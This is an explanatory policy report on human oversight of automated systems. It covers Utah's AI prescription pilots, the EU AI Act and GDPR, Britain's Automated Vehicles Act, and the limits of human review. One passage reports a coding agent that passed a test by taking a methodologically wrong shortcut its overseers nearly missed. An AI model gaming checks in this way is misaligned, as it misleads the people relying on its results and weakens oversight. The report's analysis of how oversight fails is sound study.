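Utah does not yet have these numbers. After three months, the office had no robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases. Pavelle says repeat use is "off the charts". That shows people find the service convenient, which has some value, but it does not show that they would otherwise have gone without their prescriptions.

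### Acne prescriptions and the other pilots

Utah announced three more pilots on 5 October 2026. They cover acne treatment, prescription refills and care plans for pelvic floor therapy (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). According to Vaidya's *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (2026), all three could eventually operate without a human reviewing each case.

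Nolla Health's acne pilot goes further than Doctronic's because the AI diagnoses patients and starts treatment. In return, the state has kept the task very narrow. The AI can prescribe only treatments applied to the skin, such as tretinoin and azelaic acid. Fixed rules block or escalate anyone who is under 18, is pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne.

*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports a price starting at $4.99 a month and three stages of review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. In the state's own description, two independent physicians approve each prescription in the first stage, and the final check is a monthly audit of at least 10%. If a patient suffers a severe adverse event, Nolla must report it within 24 hours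 and return to full human review.

An earlier pilot, by Legion Health, covers renewals of psychiatric drugs such as common antidepressants. Its AI must escalate at once if it detects signs of suicidal thoughts or mania. Legion and Nolla both have the numerical pass mark that Doctronic's agreement lacks:

| Pilot | Task | Agreement with doctors needed to end prior approval |
|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renew about 190 common drugs | No figure in the agreement |
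| Legion | Renew psychiatric maintenance drugs | Over 98% in the first 250 requests |
| Nolla | Diagnose acne and prescribe skin treatments | At least 95%, with no missed hard stop |

The Utah Department of Commerce also requires Legion to reach over 99% in the next 1,000 requests. Doctronic would fail Legion's test with either its 91% or its 97%, but the 97% would pass Nolla's, so that result depends on whether a second opinion counts. A strict pass mark also gives reviewers who work for the company a reason to let a doubtful case through, because one more objection could delay the launch. Nolla's use of two independent physicians is a sensible precaution against this.

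Nolla's condition about hard stops is weaker than it seems, because only patients who should be blocked test the rules. If five of the first 100 patients should be blocked, there are only five tests. Rules that failed one time in five would have about a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of passing them all. Nolla could test its rules much more thoroughly on invented patients before treating any real ones.

### Who is liable

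Utah has suspended some of its enforcement powers, but patients can still sue. Under the Doctronic agreement, the state's licensing division will not act against the company for using AI to authorise prescription renewals as long as the company keeps to the terms.

In the agreement, the division also promises not to enforce certain rules on professional conduct against a doctor who takes part "solely by being the named prescriber" and has no contact with the patient. This allows the doctor to be a supervisor in name only. In the third phase, between 90% and 95% of renewals could go out under the name of a doctor who had never looked at them. The office tells the public that there is "an accountable practitioner behind every order" and that licensing standards for the professionals involved are "untouched". The second assurance is hard to reconcile with the promise not to enforce conduct rules.

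An injured patient could still sue the company or the named doctor, who would then resemble one of Elish's moral crumple zones. Suing the company makes more sense, because it designs the AI and decides when the AI should escalate. But Doctronic declared in its terms of service that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. A patient who renewed three drugs every month at $4 each would pay $72 in six months, so the cap would be $200, however serious the injury.

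The office objected to these terms in its May memorandum, writing that Doctronic was in practice exercising the kind of clinical judgement that exposes a doctor to malpractice claims. It proposed deleting the malpractice disclaimer and lifting the cap for renewals. Its slides for the board list updated terms among the improvements to the pilot. For Nolla, the state addressed liability in advance. Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) forbids the company to disclaim or limit its liability for harm caused by the AI's outputs, and requires it to show the office its terms of service before the launch. Companies in the programme must also carry malpractice insurance that covers AI, or insure themselves.

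Insurance provides money to pay a claim, but the patient still has to prove that somebody was at fault. Courts have long judged whether doctors fell below the standard of care, but they have very little experience judging software that no doctor was checking. TechTarget reports that Mello found the Doctronic contract unclear about the company's accountability if prescribing errors injure patients.

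### The position in December 2026

The first 12 months of Doctronic's pilot ended in October 2026. The state can grant up to two one-year extensions but announced no decision in its October FAQ, and it is unclear whether the pilot is still running. Seven months after the partnership began, Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in its first phase. The published results therefore all come from a period when a doctor had to approve every renewal, and there are none for the AI acting alone.

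The state has commissioned an independent evaluation of Doctronic's data, which could correct for the company's use of its own reviewers, but the state's October FAQ gave no findings. The state has also arranged for outside evaluators to examine the newer pilots (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health have signed contracts to test AI tools and report back. Their workload may be large, since the state asked the medical board in a slide presentation for help with about 40 new proposals.

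## Laws that require a human in charge

Utah agreed not to enforce some of its rules so that an AI could renew prescriptions with fewer human checks over time. The European Union's AI Act instead requires companies to build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them, and the EU's data protection law restricts important decisions that a machine makes alone. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 frees the person in the driving seat from criminal responsibility for how a self-driving car drives. Of these three laws, only the data protection law applies in full as of December 2026.

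### The five abilities in Article 14

The EU's AI Act distinguishes the provider, which develops an AI system, from the deployer, which uses it. *Article 14* of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. This oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. How much oversight is needed depends on the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which it is used. The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify others for the deployer to put in place, or both.

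The fourth paragraph lists five things that overseers must be able to do. The first is to understand what the system can and cannot do, well enough to monitor it and detect anomalies. Drivers using Tesla's Full Self-Driving would struggle to meet that standard, because they often cannot tell when glare or fog has blinded its cameras.

They must also "remain aware" of automation bias. This is the weakest of the five clauses, since being aware of the bias does not remove it. The Pakistani doctors in Qazi's trial had taken a course in evaluating AI output critically, but flawed advice still lowered their scores.

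The third ability is to interpret the system's output correctly, using whatever tools are available. Citigroup's pop-up would be a poor tool for this because it showed only 18 of its 711 messages at a time.

Overseers must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all. Cigna's doctors nominally had this power. UnitedHealth's staff may have nominally had it too, but they allegedly risked discipline for using it.

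Finally, overseers must be able to intervene or press a stop button that halts the system "in a safe state". The safe state matters most because stopping can itself cause harm. A trading algorithm can usually stop at once without much harm, but a stopped insulin pump is safe for only a few hours, and a taxi that stops in the middle of a junction creates a new hazard.

A stricter rule applies when a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police and border work.

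Article 14 requires the provider to make active supervision possible, but a provider can comply even if the overseer never monitors the system. Article 26 partly fills this gap by requiring deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article sets a minimum review time or a share of errors that reviewers must catch.

The Act does at least treat human oversight as a backstop. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains that separate articles cover risk management, record keeping, accuracy and robustness, and that oversight is aimed particularly at the risks that remain. In principle, then, a provider cannot excuse an inaccurate system by having a person oversee it.

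### Which systems it covers, and from when

Under the European Union's AI Act, a system can be high-risk because of its use or because it is part of a regulated product. *Annex III* lists the high-risk uses. In finance, they include credit scoring, except for fraud detection, and risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance. In transport, they include safety components in road traffic management. In healthcare, they include emergency triage and deciding who is eligible for public services.

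A small difference in what a system does can determine whether it is high-risk. In one of the European Commission's examples, a system that public authorities use to invite people to cancer screening is high-risk if it evaluates whether they are eligible, but not if it only identifies people who need preventive care.

Most of the American cases would fall outside Article 14, or only partly inside it, if they happened in the EU:

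| System | Would Article 14 apply? | Reason | From |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading software and retail trading agents | No | Trading is not on the list | – |
| Self-driving cars and driver assistance | Only indirectly | Vehicle approval has its own rules | – |
| A private insurer's claims software | Probably not | The list covers pricing and risk assessment, not claims | – |
| Software that reviews public health coverage, as in WISeR | Probably | It helps decide who gets a public healthcare service | December 2027 |
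| AI in medical devices | Yes, if the device needs an outside safety assessment | Product safety law | August 2028 |

Software that only follows rules written by people, such as Cigna's list of accepted tests, may not count as AI under the Act. The Act's omission of trading is less serious because European trading rules already require hard limits and a way to cancel every order at once. Its omission of private insurers' claims decisions is harder to defend, since a wrong denial can do a patient more harm than a high premium.

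For cars, the European Commission's *Article 109* requires the Commission to take the high-risk requirements "into account" when it writes certain vehicle approval rules, which gives it considerable freedom over how much of Article 14 to include in them.

The high-risk rules were due to start applying in August 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July, six days before that deadline, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to the law firm Cooley (2026), the main reason for the longer delay was that the technical standards companies would use to show compliance were not ready. That is a fair reason to wait, because without a standard it is hard for engineers to know what "effectively overseen" requires.

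The amended law also exempts systems already on the market when the rules start to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. Cooley adds that the exemption covers a whole model, so a company that has lawfully sold one unit before the deadline can keep selling identical ones. A company with a poorly supervised product therefore has a reason not to change its design.

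Article 14 may never apply in full to some products. The Commission can limit it where other product law gives equal or better protection, and must specify those cases by August 2027. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) lists medical devices among the sectors where this could reduce duplicate rules.

### When a score is already a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018 and covers decisions about people in any sector. It gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person can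 still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

Under guidance that European data protection authorities adopted before the law took effect, a company cannot use the word "solely" to avoid the law just by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. Human involvement must be more than a token gesture, and the person involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision. Cigna's doctors, who spent 1.2 seconds on each claim, would probably not have met that standard.

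Oversight is harder to judge when one company runs the software and another employs the human. The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, dealt with this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and passes the scores to banks and others. A woman identified in the judgment as OQ was refused a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held and to erase some of it. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

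The data protection commissioner of the German state of Hesse rejected her complaint. She appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether calculating the score could itself be an automated decision.

The CJEU ruled that producing a credit score can itself be a decision under Article 22. It read "decision" broadly enough to include a probability, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA calculated the score automatically. The remaining question was whether the score significantly affected the applicant. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks almost always refused loans to consumers with low scores, and the CJEU concluded that a score with such a "determining role" does significantly affect the applicant.

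The judges were also worried about a gap in the law. If only the bank counted as making the decision, OQ could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA. The bank would have to explain the decision, but it generally would not know how SCHUFA had reached the score. Under the ruling, SCHUFA needs one of the three exceptions to calculate such scores. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that German law provided one, because the law regulated the use of scores but not their calculation.

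Under the judgment, how much the human actually relies on the machine matters more than the human's title. A court applying it to a program like nH Predict would look at how often staff departed from the estimate, regardless of UnitedHealth's policy. But the case concerned a score that one company sold to another, and the court set no percentage at which reliance becomes too heavy. Frequent agreement is also ambiguous evidence, because bank staff who read every file carefully would still agree with a very accurate score nearly all the time.

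The exceptions also limit the protection, because a lender that can rely on a contract or consent may automate the decision and involve a human only when someone asks. The safeguard then depends on people appealing, and Cigna expected only 5% of its patients to appeal. The EU is also considering changes to the GDPR, but these were still under negotiation in August 2026, according to White & Case.

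### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which covers England, Wales and Scotland, a car travels autonomously only if its own equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings to intervene immediately. The government can authorise cars that do this safely and legally. The government's safety principles must aim for at least the standard of a careful and competent human driver, which is higher than the average-driver benchmark used in most crash comparisons.

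Every authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company that answers to the government for how the car drives. The person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge", who commits no offence if the car runs a red light while driving itself. They must still be fit to drive, and they keep duties unrelated to controlling the car, such as insuring it. A licensed operator must oversee any car that can complete a journey without a user-in-charge.

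The immunity covers criminal offences. An earlier law, from 2018, covers compensation and makes the insurer pay the victims of a crash that a self-driving car causes. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. Victims do not first have to prove how much the company and the person in the seat were each to blame, unlike the plaintiffs in the Miami case, where the jury divided responsibility between Tesla and the driver.

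In return, the government can fine companies or withdraw a car's authorisation, and withholding safety information or giving false information can be a crime. These penalties are meant to deter conduct like Cruise's incomplete reports to its regulators.

The handover is the difficult moment. An authorised car can issue a "transition demand" telling the user-in-charge to take control, and the user's immunity ends when the time allowed for this runs out. The car must give the user enough time to prepare and must deal safely with the situation if the user doesn't respond. These requirements partly address Bainbridge's objection to sudden takeovers, but the Act does not specify how many seconds the user must be given, and someone absorbed in a film may need more time than engineers expect.

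The Act would not have protected Rafaela Vasquez from blame, because Uber employed her to monitor the car and intervene. Nor would it protect people using Tesla's current driver assistance, since they must watch the road. The Act does make it an offence to market a car in a way that could confuse people into thinking it can drive itself when the government has not authorised it to.

Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, but much of it depends on detailed regulations. In June 2025 the government said that it aimed to implement the full Act in the second half of 2027, and that it would allow pilots of taxi and bus-like services without a safety driver from spring 2026. On that timetable, people in the driving seat cannot yet claim the immunity.

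### Ben Green's case against oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the policy researcher Ben Green surveyed 41 policies from around the world. Some restricted decisions made solely by machines, as the GDPR does. Others required that officials remain free to depart from an algorithm's advice, or that their involvement be "meaningful".

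Green first objects that these policies rely on abilities people mostly lack. Experiments show that people defer to bad advice, override good advice, and cannot reliably tell the two apart. Explanations and training have not fixed this.

His second objection is that the policies legitimise flawed systems. An agency can answer doubts about an algorithm's accuracy or fairness by pointing to the official who has the final say. The agency then buys a system it might otherwise have rejected, and the official takes the blame for its mistakes.

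Green proposes putting the burden of proof on the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that its staff can oversee it as the agency proposes. The public or its representatives would then review that case and could reject it.

The clinical experiments support much of the first objection but not its strongest form. Radiologists in Spitzer's study rejected most of GPT-4's wrong diagnoses when they saw its reasoning. In the mammogram experiment, inexperienced radiologists seldom gave the right rating when the AI was wrong. People's ability to catch errors evidently varies a great deal with the task and how the AI's output is displayed, which is a reason to measure that ability before relying on it, as Green proposes, rather than assume it is zero.

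Defenders of oversight can also reply that humans can hear appeals as well as catch errors in a stream of decisions. Van Terheyden got his $350 because an outside reviewer looked at his case, and a patient can tell a reviewer facts that no billing code contains. Hearing appeals doesn't require constant vigilance, though it helps only those who appeal.

People can notice situations that the designers did not foresee, but only if they are looking. Uber's software did not account for pedestrians outside crosswalks. Its operators knew to expect them, but the operator in Tempe was not watching the road.

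Somebody must bear responsibility for what a machine does, because the machine cannot, but the responsible party need not be the person nearest the machine. The British Act assigns responsibility to a company, which can change the software and pay a large fine, while a clerk with two hundred cases to approve in a morning can do neither.

These replies justify keeping people available for appeals and unusual cases. They are a much weaker argument for requiring an official to approve every decision, which is the kind of rule Green criticizes most effectively. His survey covered government algorithms, so we can't tell from it how often private companies use human approval in the same way.

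### Can human review keep pace with agents?

Shaping Tomorrow's *After Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), a review of financial authorities' publications, reports that the Bank of England discussed this problem with regulated firms in February 2026. According to the Bank's summary, the idea of a human in the loop was "challenged by the rise of agentic AI", and the usual methods of validating models "wouldn't be sustainable" as agents multiplied. Firms wanted to move towards testing, monitoring and limits on outcomes.

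In May the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), which brings together the world's market regulators, published guidance for supervisors. It noted that some members were experimenting with AI that oversees other AI, and that concern about control and accountability was rising. In June the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the global financial system, proposed 12 practices for boards and senior managers.

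Shaping Tomorrow's evidence does not fully support its conclusion that regulators have conceded that human oversight cannot keep up. The bluntest remarks came from a meeting with firms, which would save money if they had to review less. Shaping Tomorrow also reports that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, an American bank regulator, still wants human oversight "embedded in workflows". American regulators have stated that their guidance on validating models does not apply to generative or agentic AI, but this does not mean they have decided that nobody can supervise agents.

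The firms are right, though, that people cannot review every decision. At 30 seconds each, one person can review 960 decisions in an eight-hour day, and a busy agent could make that many in minutes. Trading regulators accepted this long ago when they required automatic limits on orders. AI systems that supervise other AI systems could apply such limits to less predictable behaviour, but they may share the weaknesses of the systems they check.

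*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a study from the research institute Data & Society, looks at the same problem from the reviewer's side. Passi and Singh observed biologists and computer scientists in a computational biology laboratory as they tested agents, including Claude Code and Codex, on ordinary research tasks. They also interviewed people who build, use and study agents.

In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and the agent passed. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". The team discovered the shortcut only when it examined the agent's steps.

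Some programming languages count from zero and others from one, so an agent that moves data between them can also attach every label to the wrong video frame. This error could go unnoticed because the code still runs and the graph looks plausible.

But checking an agent's steps is slow. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words to answer a question about the birthplaces of American presidents. At 240 words a minute, reading the log would take half an hour, which is probably longer than it would take to look up the answer.

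They argue that a person needs enough knowledge of the system, a view of what it is doing and real control over it to intervene effectively. In their experience, builders tend to provide controls, such as a pause button, but neglect to help users understand the system and see what it is doing. They want builders to let users click on part of a result to see the steps behind it, give clear guidance on setting an agent's limits in advance, and show only the few signs that matter for a task. They say organisations that deploy agents should secure access to logs and a right to independent review before adopting a system, give overseers time, training and the power to halt it, and add checks above the individual user.

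The study covers only one laboratory, whose staff tested agents for a living and had expertise and time that most users lack, so it cannot show how often agents take such shortcuts. But specialists who were looking for faults nearly missed one, and a busy employee would be even more likely to miss one.

### What evidence would show active supervision

A company can easily document that it has a supervisor. It takes different records to show that the supervisor does anything:

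| Rule | Easy to produce | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | A manual, a training certificate and a stop button | Share of known errors that overseers catch in realistic tests |
| GDPR, Article 22 | An employee's name on each decision | How often staff depart from the score when the file contradicts it |
| Automated Vehicles Act | A handover procedure | How many users respond in time, and what the car does when they don't |
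| Trading rules | A yearly certificate | Time from alert to action in unannounced drills |
| California's rule for health insurers | A doctor's signature | Outside doctors' findings on a random sample of denials |

The British rule is the easiest to check because the car records its own driving and nobody has to prove that a person was paying attention.

For the other rules, a regulator can't judge from the number of overrides alone whether a reviewer is improving decisions. A reviewer who never overrides the machine is suspicious, but frequent overrides may be doing harm. In the first worked example, the reviewer stops 54 errors but also replaces 98 correct decisions with wrong ones. The log would show 152 overrides, which could pass for diligent work even though nearly two-thirds of them made the decision worse.

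A regulator could get a clearer answer by having a company insert decisions it knows are wrong into the reviewers' ordinary work, with a safeguard to stop any they miss. If reviewers catch 30 of 50, their detection rate is probably between 46% and 74%. If they catch none, the rate is very unlikely to be above 6%.

The planted errors have to be rare, because people catch a larger share of errors when errors are common. If one in every 200 decisions contains a planted error, a test with 50 planted errors needs 10,000 decisions. Ten doctors spending five minutes on each file would review that many in about two weeks. Cigna's busiest doctor, at her pace in early 2022, would have needed about five days alone.

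A test that uses planted errors covers only the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant. Regulators would also need independent experts to re-examine a random sample of real decisions, using the full file and without knowing what the machine or the first reviewer had concluded. For AI agents, the file would have to include the steps the agent took as well as the result, because reviewers who saw only the result could miss mistakes in how the agent reached it.
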